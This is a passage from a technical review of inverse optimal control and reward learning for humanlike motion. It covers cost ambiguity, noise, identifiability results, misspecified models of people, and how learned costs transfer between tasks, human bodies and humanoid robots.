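∫₀ᵀ (8x² + 2u² + 6xu) dt = 2 ∫₀ᵀ (4x² + u²) dt + 3x(T)² − 3x(0)²

If the body has to go from x = 1 to x = 0.5, the last two terms add up to −2.25 for every possible movement. The second cost is then 2.25 less than twice the first, so the same movement minimises both. A researcher therefore couldn't tell which cost was right from recordings of movements between fixed endpoints, however many or accurate they were.

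For such tasks, not knowing which cost is right does no harm, because a robot would move in the same way under either. But suppose the body starts at x = 1, moves for one second and can end anywhere. Under both costs, its acceleration must still equal 4x throughout the movement, but the final velocity differs. Under the first cost, the body should arrive with zero velocity, which gives a final position of 1/cosh 2, or about 0.27. The second cost adds a penalty of 3x(T)² for ending far from the resting place. The body should therefore still be moving toward the resting place at the end, at a speed 1.5 times its distance from it, which gives a final position of 1/(cosh 2 + 0.75 sinh 2), or about 0.15.

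The same ambiguity therefore matters in one task but not in another. It also helps explain why reaching for a bar, which leaves the endpoint free, is more informative than reaching for a point.

### Different costs, similar movements

Minimum jerk and minimum acceleration do not predict identical reaches, but they come close. For a hand that starts and stops at rest, the derivation that gave a fifth-order polynomial for jerk gives a third-order one for acceleration:

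x(s) = x₀ + D(3s² − 2s³)

The gap between the two predictions is 3Ds²(1 − s)²(1 − 2s), where, as before, s is the elapsed fraction of the duration and D is the distance. The gap is zero at the start, the midpoint and the end, and it is largest about 28% and 72% of the way through, when it reaches 5.4% of the distance. For a 30 cm reach, the predicted positions of the hand differ by at most 1.6 cm.

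The table compares the two predictions for a 30 cm reach that takes 0.6 seconds.

| Measurement | Minimum jerk | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Straight | Straight |
| Distance covered in the first 0.166 seconds | 4.0 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Peak speed | 0.94 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Acceleration at the start | 0 | 5 m/s² |

Whether researchers can tell minimum jerk from minimum acceleration depends on what they measure. The shape of the path does not distinguish them. Position over time is better, although a 1.6 cm gap between the predicted positions could easily be lost in the variation between reaches. Peak speed is better still, because it is 1.875 times the mean speed for minimum jerk and 1.5 times for minimum acceleration.

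Even peak speed can mislead if a researcher misjudges when the movement begins and ends. Under minimum jerk, the hand covers less than 1% of the distance in the first tenth of the time, and the same in the last tenth. A researcher who missed these slow stretches would measure a peak speed of only 1.53 times the mean, and might conclude that the person was minimising acceleration. To avoid this, they would have to trim the predicted movements in the same way as the recorded ones.

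Composite costs make the problem worse, because a change in one weight can partly offset a change in another. In simulations, Bečanović and colleagues recovered wrong weights that produced nearly the right movement and fitted the noisy recording slightly better than the right weights did. They compare this to overfitting in machine learning and suggest fitting several movements at once.

### Noise and missing costs

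A popular shortcut is to put the recorded movement into the optimality conditions, the equations that a movement must satisfy if no small change can improve it, and choose the weights that come closest to satisfying them. This avoids the slow nested search because it doesn't require computing any movements. If the total cost is a weighted sum, finding the weights is usually a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve almost instantly.

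In the earlier example of a person touching a bar 12 cm above a mark, the energy cost was h² and the smoothness cost was (h − 20)². At 12 cm, raising the hand increases the energy cost at a rate of 24 per centimeter and reduces the smoothness cost at a rate of 16. These effects cancel if energy has a weight of 0.4 and smoothness 0.6, the same ratio that the nested search found by trial and error.

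The weakness of the shortcut is that it minimises how badly the recording violates the equations, which may have little to do with how far the recorded movement is from the predicted one. Suppose that a person makes a perfect minimum-jerk reach of 30 cm in 0.6 seconds, and the candidates are squared acceleration, with weight w, and squared jerk, with weight 1 − w. The optimality condition is:

w x⁽⁴⁾ − (1 − w) x⁽⁶⁾ = 0

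where x⁽⁴⁾ and x⁽⁶⁾ are the fourth and sixth derivatives of the hand's position. In a perfect recording x⁽⁶⁾ is zero, so the method correctly sets w to zero.

A measurement error of 0.1 mm, rippling ten times a second, is enough to make the method pick the wrong cost. Each differentiation multiplies the size of the ripple by about 63. After four differentiations, the ripple is about 1,600 m/s⁴, nearly twice the largest value in the reach itself, and after six it is about 6 million m/s⁶. Any weight on jerk therefore causes an enormous violation, so the method puts all the weight on acceleration, even though the recording is always within 0.1 mm of the minimum-jerk reach and is up to 1.6 cm from the minimum-acceleration one. A nested search would have picked jerk. Smoothing the recording first would remove this ripple, but not errors that change as slowly as the movement does.

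Simulations show the same weakness. According to Bečanović and colleagues, earlier work on a two-joint arm found large errors in both the weights and the movements with only 0.1 degrees of noise in the joint angles. Statisticians have also proved that the shortcut is inconsistent for noisy data, meaning it may not approach the right answer however many recordings are added.

The faster method that Bečanović and colleagues propose requires the computed movement to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly, and minimises the distance between this movement and the recorded one. With noise of up to 10 degrees, the error in the recovered movement grew only in proportion to the noise. The method could in principle settle on a movement that satisfies these conditions without being the best one, although this did not happen in the simulations, which used a simple arm.

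Leaving costs out of the candidate set causes problems even when the data have no noise. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) constructed a small abstract example in which no combination of five candidate costs could make the observed point optimal. They compared methods on 100 noisy copies of that point. The nested search found the nearest point that some combination could make optimal, which was 4.09 units away on average. The shortcut chose weights whose optimal point was 6.98 units away.

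A researcher with real data would not know the true distance, and a nested search might miss the nearest point. Bečanović and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound on the distance, which was 3.78 in this example. A researcher can reject the list of candidates if this bound exceeds the largest acceptable error. The size of the violation can't be used this way, because what counts as small varies widely between problems. So far, though, the bound applies to costs with a simple quadratic form. A small distance also does not prove that the list is complete, since one candidate may stand in for a missing one.

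### Finger forces and a uniqueness theorem

Finger forces are the best example in movement science of a cost that researchers can recover, at least under certain conditions. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011), in *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems*, begin with a case in which they can't. Suppose that a person presses with four fingers to produce a required total force, and each finger always contributes the same share. If finger i produces a force Fᵢ and has a share aᵢ, both of these costs predict the shares perfectly:

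F₁²/a₁ + F₂²/a₂ + F₃²/a₃ + F₄²/a₄

F₁³/a₁² + F₂³/a₂² + F₃³/a₃² + F₄³/a₄²

At the best combination of forces, moving a little force from one finger to another does not change the total cost, so every finger has the same marginal cost. This is 2Fᵢ/aᵢ under the first formula and 3(Fᵢ/aᵢ)² under the second. Under both formulas, the marginal costs are equal across fingers when each finger's force is proportional to its share aᵢ. The same is true of infinitely many other formulas. The example is close to reality, because the fingers' shares stay fairly constant when people hold heavier objects.

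The remedy is to add a second requirement and vary it separately. Suppose that three equally strong fingers have to produce 30 newtons between them. A squared cost and a cubed cost both predict 10 newtons from each finger. Now suppose that the first finger also has to produce 12 newtons more than the third, as it might to stop an object from tilting. The squared cost predicts forces of 16, 10 and 4 newtons, while the cubed cost predicts about 15.4, 11.2 and 3.4, so the middle finger's force can show which of the two costs is right.

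Terekhov, Pesin and colleagues (2009), in *An analytical approach to the problem of inverse optimization with additive objective functions*, proved a theorem that generalises this. For tasks whose requirements are linear equations, as in the example, the cost is essentially unique if four conditions hold:

- The cost is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate costs for each finger.
- The task has at least two requirements, such as a total force and a turning effect.
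- The researcher varies the requirements independently, so that with two requirements the recorded forces cover a surface instead of a single curve.
- The requirements do not split the fingers into groups that can be treated separately.

The last condition rules out tasks that fix the force of an individual finger. For example, if a task fixes both the total force of three fingers and the combined force of the outer two, it also fixes the force of the middle finger, so any cost for that finger would fit the data.

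"Essentially unique" allows for a change of scale, an added constant, and linear terms that the requirements fix anyway. A few trials with different requirements can determine the linear terms. The theorem covers only the range of forces that people produced, so it doesn't establish the cost of pressing harder.

Terekhov and Zatsiorsky tested the theory on 121 simulated solutions for which they knew the true cost. They fitted the cost once with polynomials and once with exponentials. The two formulas looked nothing like each other or the true one, but all three gave nearly the same curves within the range of the data. One polynomial included third and fourth powers where the true cost had only a square. Because quite different lists of terms can describe the same cost, it is risky to read much into the weights on individual terms.

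They also compared a nested search with a method that minimises the violation of the optimality conditions. On noisy data the two were about equally accurate on average, but the nested search was less stable once the noise exceeded about 20% of the spread in the data. These results seem to differ from those for arm movements, probably because steady finger forces do not have to be differentiated over time, so small measurement errors do not grow in the same way.

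When the task had only one requirement, the optimality-condition method could not produce an answer because its equations had no unique solution. The nested search did produce an answer, but when the data were generated from a modified cost, it returned something much closer to the original cost. A researcher with real data would have had no sign of this error, because the true cost would be unknown.

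Niu, Terekhov and colleagues (2012) applied the theory to real grasping in *Reconstruction of the unknown optimization cost functions*. The recorded finger forces tended to lie on a plane, as they must under the theorem when a task has two requirements. Other tasks have given negative results. In one, which involved producing a force in a set direction, no additive cost could explain the results. Such failures count in the method's favour because they show that the assumption of an additive cost can be tested and rejected.

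These results don't guarantee a unique answer for reaching, because the equations of a moving arm are nonlinear and a cost such as mechanical work depends on several joints at once. They do suggest that varying several requirements of a reach independently should reveal more about the cost than recording the same reach many times.

### What different data reveal about a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much of a reward each kind of data could reveal if there were an unlimited amount of it. The analysis covers an idealised world with a finite number of states, where each step from one state to the next earns a reward and later rewards count for less. It also assumes that the model of the person, including the amount of noise in their choices, is correct.

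| Data | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Everything except which actions are best |
| Noisily optimal actions in every state | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at every starting state, and the rewards for steps that no run can reach |
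| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the reward, and in some tasks much more |

Potential shaping assigns a number, the potential, to every state. At each step, it adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Over a whole movement, the intermediate potentials cancel and only those at the start and end remain. Adding 6xu to the cost of the moving body worked the same way, with a potential of 3x², except that the sign is reversed because cost is negative reward.

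Comparing clips can remove this ambiguity because clips end in different states. If a person compares a clip that stops at 0.27 with one that stops at 0.15, the extra 3x² affects which has the higher reward. In this idealised setting, comparisons can reveal more about a reward than demonstrations can.

Noisy comparisons also reveal more than error-free ones. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry rule implies that the second gap in reward is about twice the first. If they always choose A over B and B over C, the data show the order but not the sizes of the gaps. The sizes matter when a robot can't be sure of the outcome of an action. Suppose an ambitious step has even odds of looking excellent, with a reward of 10, or terrible, with a reward of 0, because the foot slips. Its average reward is 5, so the robot should take the risk if an ordinary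 step is worth 4 but not if it is worth 6. Error-free comparisons would be identical in both cases, because the order of the three outcomes is the same.

The strongest result in the table depends on judges comparing clips of any length, even a single step with no movement. Real judges usually see clips of equal length, such as the 2.5-second ones used to train MotionCritic. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting clip length to future work, but one consequence is that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect the comparisons. For example, adding 0.1 per step adds 5 to every 50-step clip. But a robot that could choose how long to take would gain an extra point by taking 60 steps instead of 50. If the constant were large enough, the robot would take longer than necessary, and nothing in the judges' data would prevent this.

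Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is often harmless. For most of these data types, every reward that fits the data leads to the right behaviour in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because of cases like the risky step.

A change of environment is more dangerous. If a robot's foot slips half the time in simulation, a reward of 10 for a firm step and 0 for a slip has the same average as 0 for a firm step and 10 for a slip, so demonstrations in the simulation can't distinguish the two rewards. On a real floor where the foot never slips, the first reward would give each step 10 points and the second none. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of outcomes differ between two environments for enough actions, rewards learned from demonstrations in one may be almost unconstrained in the other. The proof depends on letting the reward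 vary with an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

### A wrong model of the person

All of these results assume that the researcher knows how people's rewards produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) drop this assumption in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give exact conditions under which a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models without making the inferred reward faulty. They expect any model of people to contain some error, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward. They cite experiments in which wrong models of people caused large errors in the reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

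Habit is one example in human movement. In the wrist-shaking experiment, people kept using the stiff solution if it was the last one they had tried, even though it took far more effort. An inverse method that assumes noisy optimality would infer a reward that gives no weight to saving effort, or even favors stiffness. More recordings of the same people would only make that estimate look more reliable.

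Learning the reward and the model of the person together doesn't solve the problem. The stiff wrist is still consistent with someone who dislikes effort and follows habit, and also with someone who likes stiffness and acts optimally. Skalse and Abate describe earlier proofs that behaviour alone can't rule out such degenerate answers, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. Researchers need other evidence, such as the experimenters' method of imposing one solution and then seeing whether people keep it.

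Whether a wrong model matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward inferred for imitation need not match the person's real motives, as long as it helps the imitation. A robot builder who only wants a humanoid to copy a recorded walk can therefore tolerate an error that would invalidate a scientist's explanation of walking.

### Equal accuracy, different motions

These results suggest that two reward models could predict people's comparisons of naturalness equally well and still produce different motions when robots are trained to maximise them. None of the sources tests this on robots.

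Suppose a generator makes clips of people walking, and its faults occur together, so that clips with smoother motion always have a fuller arm swing. Suppose also that each clip gets the same score, from 1 to 5, for both qualities. One reward model could learn to score smoothness and another to score arm swing. They would make the same prediction for every pair of clips, so their test accuracy would be identical.

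A robot can vary smoothness and arm swing separately. It might glide along with its arms at its sides under the first reward, and swing its arms widely while the rest of its body jerked under the second. Another 50,000 comparisons of clips from the same generator would not help tell the rewards apart, because smoothness and arm swing would still go together in every clip.

In practice the two qualities would rarely match perfectly, so more comparisons would help a little. Suppose that for a typical pair of clips, one reward model predicts an 88% chance that people prefer the first clip and the other predicts 85%. If the first model is right, it would take about a thousand such comparisons, on average, for the evidence to favour it by 55 to 1. The same problem arises with minimum jerk and minimum acceleration, whose predictions differ, though the usual data hardly show it.

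The prediction would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random settings, and keep those with equal accuracy on held-out clips. They would then train a robot with each remaining model and measure how much the resulting motions differ. If the motions were nearly the same, the ambiguity in the reward would be harmless for that robot and task.

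### Choosing comparisons on which the candidates disagree

If reward models make different predictions about motions that nobody has compared, researchers can ask people to compare those motions. In the walking example, they could show judges one clip with a smoothness of 3 and an arm swing of 1, and another with a smoothness of 1 and an arm swing of 3. The first reward model predicts an 88% chance that people prefer the first clip, and the second predicts 12%. One judgement in favour of the first clip multiplies the odds of the first model over the second by about 7, and two multiply them by about 55. Allowing for some noisy answers, about three of these comparisons should distinguish the models as well as the thousand ordinary ones.

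The original generator might never produce such clips. Robots trained with the competing reward models would be a good source, since each robot should find the motions that its own model overrates. Judges could then compare the robots' motions side by side.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. The researcher chooses the environments in which an expert acts. Each environment rules out some rewards, and the researcher picks the next environment to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. If the researcher can design any environment, a few are enough to recover the reward up to its scale and an added constant. Neither changes the best behavior in the paper's setting, where the task never ends, but the constant can change it for a robot that chooses how long to take.

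*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether two environments differ enough to recover the reward from noisily optimal experts. It also shows that recovery is easier if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, much like a list of basis costs, though the list may leave out something that matters. Some parts of a reward can't be recovered because they never affect behaviour. For example, if a person likes sunshine but can't affect the weather, observing more experts in different environments won't reveal that preference, though this matters little if the robot can't affect the weather either.

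Choosing comparisons by disagreement can also fail. In their work on human preferences, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Disagreement is only a rough guide to how informative a judgement will be, because models can also disagree about bizarre motions that no robot would make. Models can also share a mistake. If every candidate fails to penalize foot sliding, they won't disagree about it, and the method won't select the clips that would expose the problem.

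A forced choice can hide a mistake that both robots make, even when the clips show it. If both robots slide their feet, the judge still has to pick one, and the answer counts as support for that robot's reward. An "all bad" option, like the one the MotionCritic judges had, would let people reject both.

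## Does a cost found in one task or body hold in another?

Even a correctly recovered cost might fit only the movements it came from. This matters more to robot builders than to movement scientists, because robot builders want to use the cost for unrecorded motions on a nonhuman body. There is fairly encouraging evidence that a cost transfers between healthy people doing the same task, but weaker evidence that it transfers between tasks.

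### One cost for everyone reaching for a bar

The best recent case for a general cost is *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which refits the reaches of 15 people from the bar-reaching data of Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues. It concludes that one cost can predict all of these reaches, from all five starting postures. The weights in this cost are the same for everyone but change during the reach.

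The researchers divided each reach into short sections, each with its own weights on seven basis costs. They started with guessed weights, computed the best movement for them, and then adjusted the weights to make the recorded reaches more probable than the computed movement. They accepted an adjustment only if the next computed movement was closer to the recordings in both joint angles and joint velocities. They added each accepted movement to the set of alternatives that the weights had to make less probable than the recorded reaches.

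The weights were fitted at three levels of generality, and the results were compared with the constant weights from the 2011 analysis. The table gives the joint-angle error, averaged over the five postures.

| Weights | Sets of weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing, fitted to each person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| Changing, fitted to each person | 15 | 12.5° |
| Changing, fitted to everyone together | 1 | 12.5° |
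| Constant, from the 2011 analysis | One for each person | 15.7° |

The paper reports an average of 11.17 degrees for the second and third rows, and an improvement of 27.65% over the 2011 weights. However, 11.17 is the first row's figure for the fifth posture alone. Someone seems to have copied it, along with the figures for the separate joints, into the rows for the overall averages. Averaging the five postures gives an improvement of 20%.

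The corrected figures are better evidence for sharing a cost between people than between postures. Replacing 15 sets of weights with one hardly changes the error, but using the same weights for every posture adds nearly 3 degrees. Some of that increase may occur simply because fewer weights allow less flexibility. More than half of the improvement over the 2011 weights comes from one posture, for which the error fell from 16.2 to 7.8 degrees. For two others, it fell by less than a degree.

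The comparison also gives the new cost an advantage. Its model has seven weights for each section, which covers only about two recorded moments, whereas the 2011 weights stay the same throughout. The 2011 analysis chose its weights mainly to match the fingertip's path, so it is at a disadvantage when scored on joint angles.

A fairer baseline would be constant weights fitted by the same method to the same angles. The group's earlier study gives some idea of how that might turn out. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) fitted one person's reaches from each posture separately. The average error was 10.4 degrees with constant weights, 6.4 with weights that changed across six sections and 5.6 with eight. Even the constant weights did much better than the 2011 weights do in the table, but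 the two studies aren't directly comparable because one person's reaches from one posture are easier to fit.

Mehrdad and colleagues also tested whether weights fitted to one person's reaches could predict a second person's. The error was about 8 degrees, much the same as for the first person's own reaches that were left out of the fitting. The later study has no such test, because all 15 people in it supplied some of the reaches used for fitting. Two people are a small sample, but the result agrees with the finding that healthy people can share weights.

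### Changing weights and missing costs

The shared cost consists mostly of joint acceleration, with a little torque change in the middle of the reach, whereas the 2011 analysis gave energy the largest share. The 2026 reanalysis attributes the disagreement partly to the poor fit of the 2011 weights, since many different mixtures can fit equally badly. This criticism is reasonable, but it may also apply to the reanalysis, which has an average error of 12.5 degrees. An error that size at the shoulder would move the fingertip of a straight 60 cm arm by about 13 cm.

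The weight on acceleration was high at the start and end of the reach and lower in between. The researchers suggest that people avoid abrupt commands at the start and steady the hand at the end. The changing weight may also compensate for a cost missing from the reanalysis. The 2011 analysis included hand jerk and joint jerk among its candidate costs, but neither is among the seven costs in the reanalysis.

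The mathematics shows how this could happen. Suppose the weight on a joint's squared acceleration is w(s), where s is again the elapsed fraction of the duration. The best movement must then satisfy (w x″)″ = 0, so w x″ has to be a straight-line function of s. In a minimum-jerk movement, the acceleration x″ is proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). It meets the condition exactly if:

w(s) = 1 / [s(1 − s)]

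This weight is lowest at the midpoint and nearly three times as high a tenth of the way from either end. Both costs are also lowest at the same endpoint on the bar, because both grow with the square of each joint's rotation. A person who minimised joint jerk with a constant weight would therefore seem to be minimising acceleration with a weight that rises at both ends, much as the researchers found. This is an inference from the formulas, but adding joint jerk to the list and seeing whether the weights flatten out would be an easy check.

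Any joint movement whose speed rises to one peak and then falls is optimal for some pattern of changing acceleration weights, so a close fit to one reach does not show that people minimize such a cost. To support it, the same pattern must also fit other people, postures and tasks, and the reanalysis covers only one task. The researchers' next step is to study reaching in three dimensions.

### Weights that shift with the task

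An earlier study, *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control* (Oguz, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), fitted a mixture of four costs to three-dimensional reaches and found that the weights of the costs depend on the reach. Fifteen people reached from nine starting postures to nine target areas on a board. On average, joint jerk contributed 45%, hand jerk 31%, energy 15% and torque change 9%.

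The contribution of every cost changed with the target, and all except joint jerk's also changed with the starting posture. The energy and torque-change costs contributed more when the reach took the arm further from hanging straight down. Oguz and colleagues suggest that the nervous system sets the mixture according to the load on the arm. Their measure of that load explained about half of the variation in the smoothed results, but less than 30% for some people. They acknowledge that their search may not find the best weights, which makes the contributions noisy, but noise alone would not make them vary systematically with the target.

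If that is right, people would use different weights for different reaches but might set them all by the same general rule. A robot builder would then need to recover that rule, which takes data from many different reaches.

Weights may also switch between phases of one activity. In *Human Motion Segmentation using Cost Weights Recovered from Inverse Optimal Control*, Lin, Bonnet and colleagues recorded eight people doing about ten squats each. They slid a short window along each recording and, at each position, found the weights on nine costs that came closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. Joint power had the most weight while people rested between squats, and acceleration through space had the most while they moved. Using only the weight on joint power, they could tell movement from rest with 84% accuracy.

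Of the 0.6-second windows, 79% passed the researchers' test of fit, compared with only 25% of the 1.6-second windows. Longer windows would be expected to fit worse if the weights change during a squat, which takes about two seconds. Lin and colleagues point out that an incomplete list of costs could also explain the result.

The method also often returned the wrong weights when Jin, Kulić and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm with known weights in *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*. It treats each window in isolation, although the best movement now depends on what has to happen later. Their own method accounts for this and lengthens the window until there is enough data to determine the weights. It recovered the simulated weights almost exactly.

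Jin and colleagues then studied six people who did 15 squats each. During a squat, nearly all the cost weight was on joint acceleration. Between squats, 60 to 70% was on acceleration and most of the rest was on power. All six people showed this pattern. The researchers separated the two phases by whether the acceleration weight exceeded a threshold, so this method produced some of the difference between them, but the phases matched the actual squats with at least 90% accuracy.

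The weights between squats are less certain than the weights during them, because a person who is nearly standing still has little acceleration or power to minimise, and a motionless body provides no evidence about its cost function. The two studies also disagree about which acceleration matters during the squat, since Jin and colleagues did not include acceleration through space among their candidate costs. The studies agree more closely on when the weights change than on what the weights are.

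### A changed cost or a changed situation

Surroundings can change the weights even when the movement's goal stays the same. In *Learning Personalised Human Sit-to-Stand Motion Strategies via Inverse Musculoskeletal Optimal Control*, Gordon, Christou and colleagues had four people stand up from a bench with their feet on a treadmill. In some trials, the participants knew the treadmill would stay still, and in others there was a 50% chance that it would jerk and make their feet slip. The researchers compared the steady trials with those in which a slip was possible but did not occur.

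The threat alone changed how people moved. The knee angle, for example, differed significantly during 27% to 51% of the movement, depending on the person. The researchers then fitted weights for six costs: effort, instability, and the loads on the lower back, hip, knee and ankle. Of the three people whose weights they report, the weight on instability rose from 0.045 to 0.367 for one and from 0 to 0.209 for another, but stayed at 0 for the third.

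In simulations with known weights, the method's total error across the six weights averaged 0.12 and reached 0.37 at worst. The third person's weights changed by about 0.26 in total, so the method's error could explain that change. The method recovered the weight on instability much more accurately, with an average error of 0.014, which makes the two large increases more convincing. But the fitted models followed real people less closely than simulated people, and Gordon and colleagues conclude that their list of costs is probably incomplete.

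A real change in behaviour doesn't always mean that people's costs have changed. Suppose that standing up quickly takes 10 units of effort, standing up carefully takes 14, and a fall costs 100. On a steady floor, the quick way is best. On a floor where a slip is 50% likely and one slip in ten makes a quick stander fall, the quick way has an expected cost of 15 (10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100), so the careful way is better. The person's costs are the same on both floors, and only the risk differs. A model that leaves out the chance of slipping can represent the person's caution only by giving more weight to stability.

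A cost that includes a penalty for falling could transfer to floors with any level of risk, provided the robot can estimate that risk, whereas weights fitted on one floor might be wrong on another.

Two studies of walking provide a direct test of old weights on new data. Katja Mombaur's group used inverse optimal control to fit a cost with five weighted terms to the paths people take across an empty room. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, then recorded ten people walking to a table from ten places, starting in each of four directions. They refitted the five weights and added penalties for stopping in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. The table of weights gives both sets relative to the weight on time.

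| Cost | Original weight | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | Almost 0 |
| Not facing the goal | 5.2 | 1.3 |

In the researchers' earlier work, the original weights predicted paths about 0.2 m from people's average paths. With the refitted weights, the distance fell to 0.08 m, less than the typical distance between one person's path and the average (0.11 m). However, the researchers tested the refitted weights on the same paths they had used for fitting, and they had also changed the model and the solver.

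Maroger and colleagues say it is unclear why the weights differ so much. Part of the reason may be that the original experiment covered distances of up to 3.5 m and theirs up to 5.5 m. They also think the penalty on turning is probably redundant, since other terms discourage the same movements. If so, its fall to almost zero is weak evidence of how people walk. The worse predictions from the original weights matter more to anyone who wants to reuse a published cost.

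### From one body to another

Injury changes a person's body without changing the task. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) examines two men who had each had a stroke that affected one leg. The costs in this study determine how about 35 muscles share the work of producing a known movement, not how the leg moves. The researchers estimated the muscle forces from electrical recordings of ten walking cycles and fitted a mixture of 15 costs to each leg.

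They then tested each man's costs on the corresponding leg of the other man. The table shows the average error in the predicted muscle forces.

| Leg tested | Its own cost | The other man's cost |
|---|---|---|
| First man, unaffected leg | 178 N | 184 N |
| Second man, unaffected leg | 205 N | 216 N |
| First man, affected leg | 213 N | 283 N |
| Second man, affected leg | 165 N | 257 N |

For the unaffected legs, the other man's cost gave errors only 3 to 5% higher than the leg's own cost did. For the affected legs, the errors were 33% and 56% higher, and the second man's cost predicted the first man's forces worse than most of the 15 candidates did on their own. A leg's own cost has an advantage because it is fitted to the data it is tested on, but this applies to the unaffected legs too, so it can't alone explain the larger errors for the affected legs.

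The fitted weights also differed between legs. Costs based on muscle activation dominated in the unaffected legs. In the affected legs, the largest weight was on muscle power, which depends on how fast a muscle changes length. Bečanović and colleagues suggest that this might reflect spasticity, in which muscles resist being stretched quickly. Two patients are too few to establish this, but the study does show that a cost can transfer well between similar legs and badly between legs that differ in impairment.

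Robots differ from people much more than these two men differed from each other. How much this matters depends partly on what the cost penalises. A cost on the jerk of the hand gives the same hand path on any arm that can follow it. With a cost on joint acceleration, the hand path depends on the lengths of the arm's segments but not on their masses.

Under a cost on squared torque, the best movement depends on how an arm's mass is distributed, not on its total mass. If every part of the arm becomes twice as heavy, every movement needs twice the torque and its cost increases fourfold, so the same movement remains best.

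For example, suppose an arm is stretched out straight over a table, with a 2 kg upper arm and a 1 kg forearm, each 30 cm long. Replacing a hand of negligible mass with a 1 kg gripper raises the sum of the squared joint torques needed to start turning the elbow alone about twelvefold, but only about sixfold for the shoulder alone. A robot that minimised torque or torque change would therefore tend to use its elbow less than before, while one that minimised hand jerk would move its gripper along the same path as before.

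A robot that keeps the human path may look familiar but waste energy or strain its motors. Adapting the path to the robot's masses may save energy, but the robot may then move less like a person.

### Human walking costs on humanoids

Mombaur, Laumond and Yoshida (2010), in *An Optimal Control-Based Formulation to Determine Natural Locomotor Paths for Humanoid Robots*, looked for a single cost that would suit every walking path. People usually face the way they walk, but they may step sideways or diagonally to reach something nearby. The researchers wanted a humanoid to do the same without a separate rule for switching between these ways of walking.

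They chose the cost by hand, based on observations of people. It penalises time and three kinds of acceleration: forward, turning and sideways. The weight on sideways acceleration is a basic value multiplied by:

(1 + Δφ/10)(1 + d²/0.5)

where Δφ is the required turn in degrees and d is the distance to the goal in metres. If the goal is half a metre away and no turn is needed, the multiplier is 1.5, so sidestepping is cheap. If the goal is 3 metres away and the robot has to turn 90 degrees, the multiplier is 190. The formula is the same for every path, but the weight it produces can vary more than a hundredfold.

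The researchers judged the resulting paths natural in six quite different situations and then ran them on HRP-2, a humanoid robot. The cost treats the walker as a single body moving across the floor, so it doesn't require knowing the masses of the legs. The robot's speed and acceleration limits are specified separately. This makes the cost easy to transfer, but the cost leaves out much of what observers see, such as how the robot moves its arms and knees.

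Clever and Mombaur transferred more of the movement. They recorded people walking over irregular stepping stones and used a simplified three-dimensional model to infer the costs behind the motion of the feet, upper body and centre of mass. They then used the same costs to compute a separate plan for each of two very different humanoids, iCub and HRP-2, based on the robot's own properties and a new arrangement of stones. Each plan included how long each step should take. They were still working on running the plans on the real robots.

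Solving the optimization problem again for the robot's body means the robot doesn't have to copy a step that its legs can't make. But a feasible plan is not evidence that the human cost is right for the robot. To test that, researchers would have to choose a measure of success in advance, such as energy use or observers' ratings, and compare the human cost with other costs on the same robot.

### What to expect from a learned reward

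These results suggest that a naturalness reward learned from observers on one family of motions, or on one robot, should be less accurate on others unless its inputs include information about the context. None of these studies makes this prediction, and it assumes that observers' priorities shift with the situation somewhat as movers' priorities seem to.

Suppose people compare two clips of a walking robot. The first clip scores one point higher for smoothness, and the second scores one point higher for stability. On a dry floor, people give smoothness a weight of 2 and stability a weight of 1. The first clip's reward is therefore higher by 1, and under the Bradley-Terry rule 73% of people choose it. On ice, they give smoothness a weight of 1 and stability a weight of 3, so the second clip's reward is higher by 2 and only 12% choose the first.

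A reward model trained on the dry floor would score the first clip higher on both floors, so on ice it would match only 12% of people's choices. Adding comparisons made on ice would only partly fix this if the model didn't receive the floor as an input. With equal numbers of comparisons from each floor, the most accurate model of that kind would always score the second clip higher for such pairs, which would match about 58% of choices. A model that did receive the floor as an input could match about 81%.

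A model could take the type of floor, the task, the phase of the movement or the robot's masses as inputs. The hand-written formula for sidestepping is a simple example of a cost that uses such information. But a model trained only on dry floors can't learn how to use an input for ice. It needs examples from enough different situations to learn how people's priorities change.

Ordinary accuracy tests on held-out comparisons would not reveal this problem, because the held-out clips usually show the same kinds of motion as the training clips. MotionCritic was also tested on motions from a different generator, but only with human bodies. A stricter test would hold out a whole family of motions, such as squats, or every clip of one robot.

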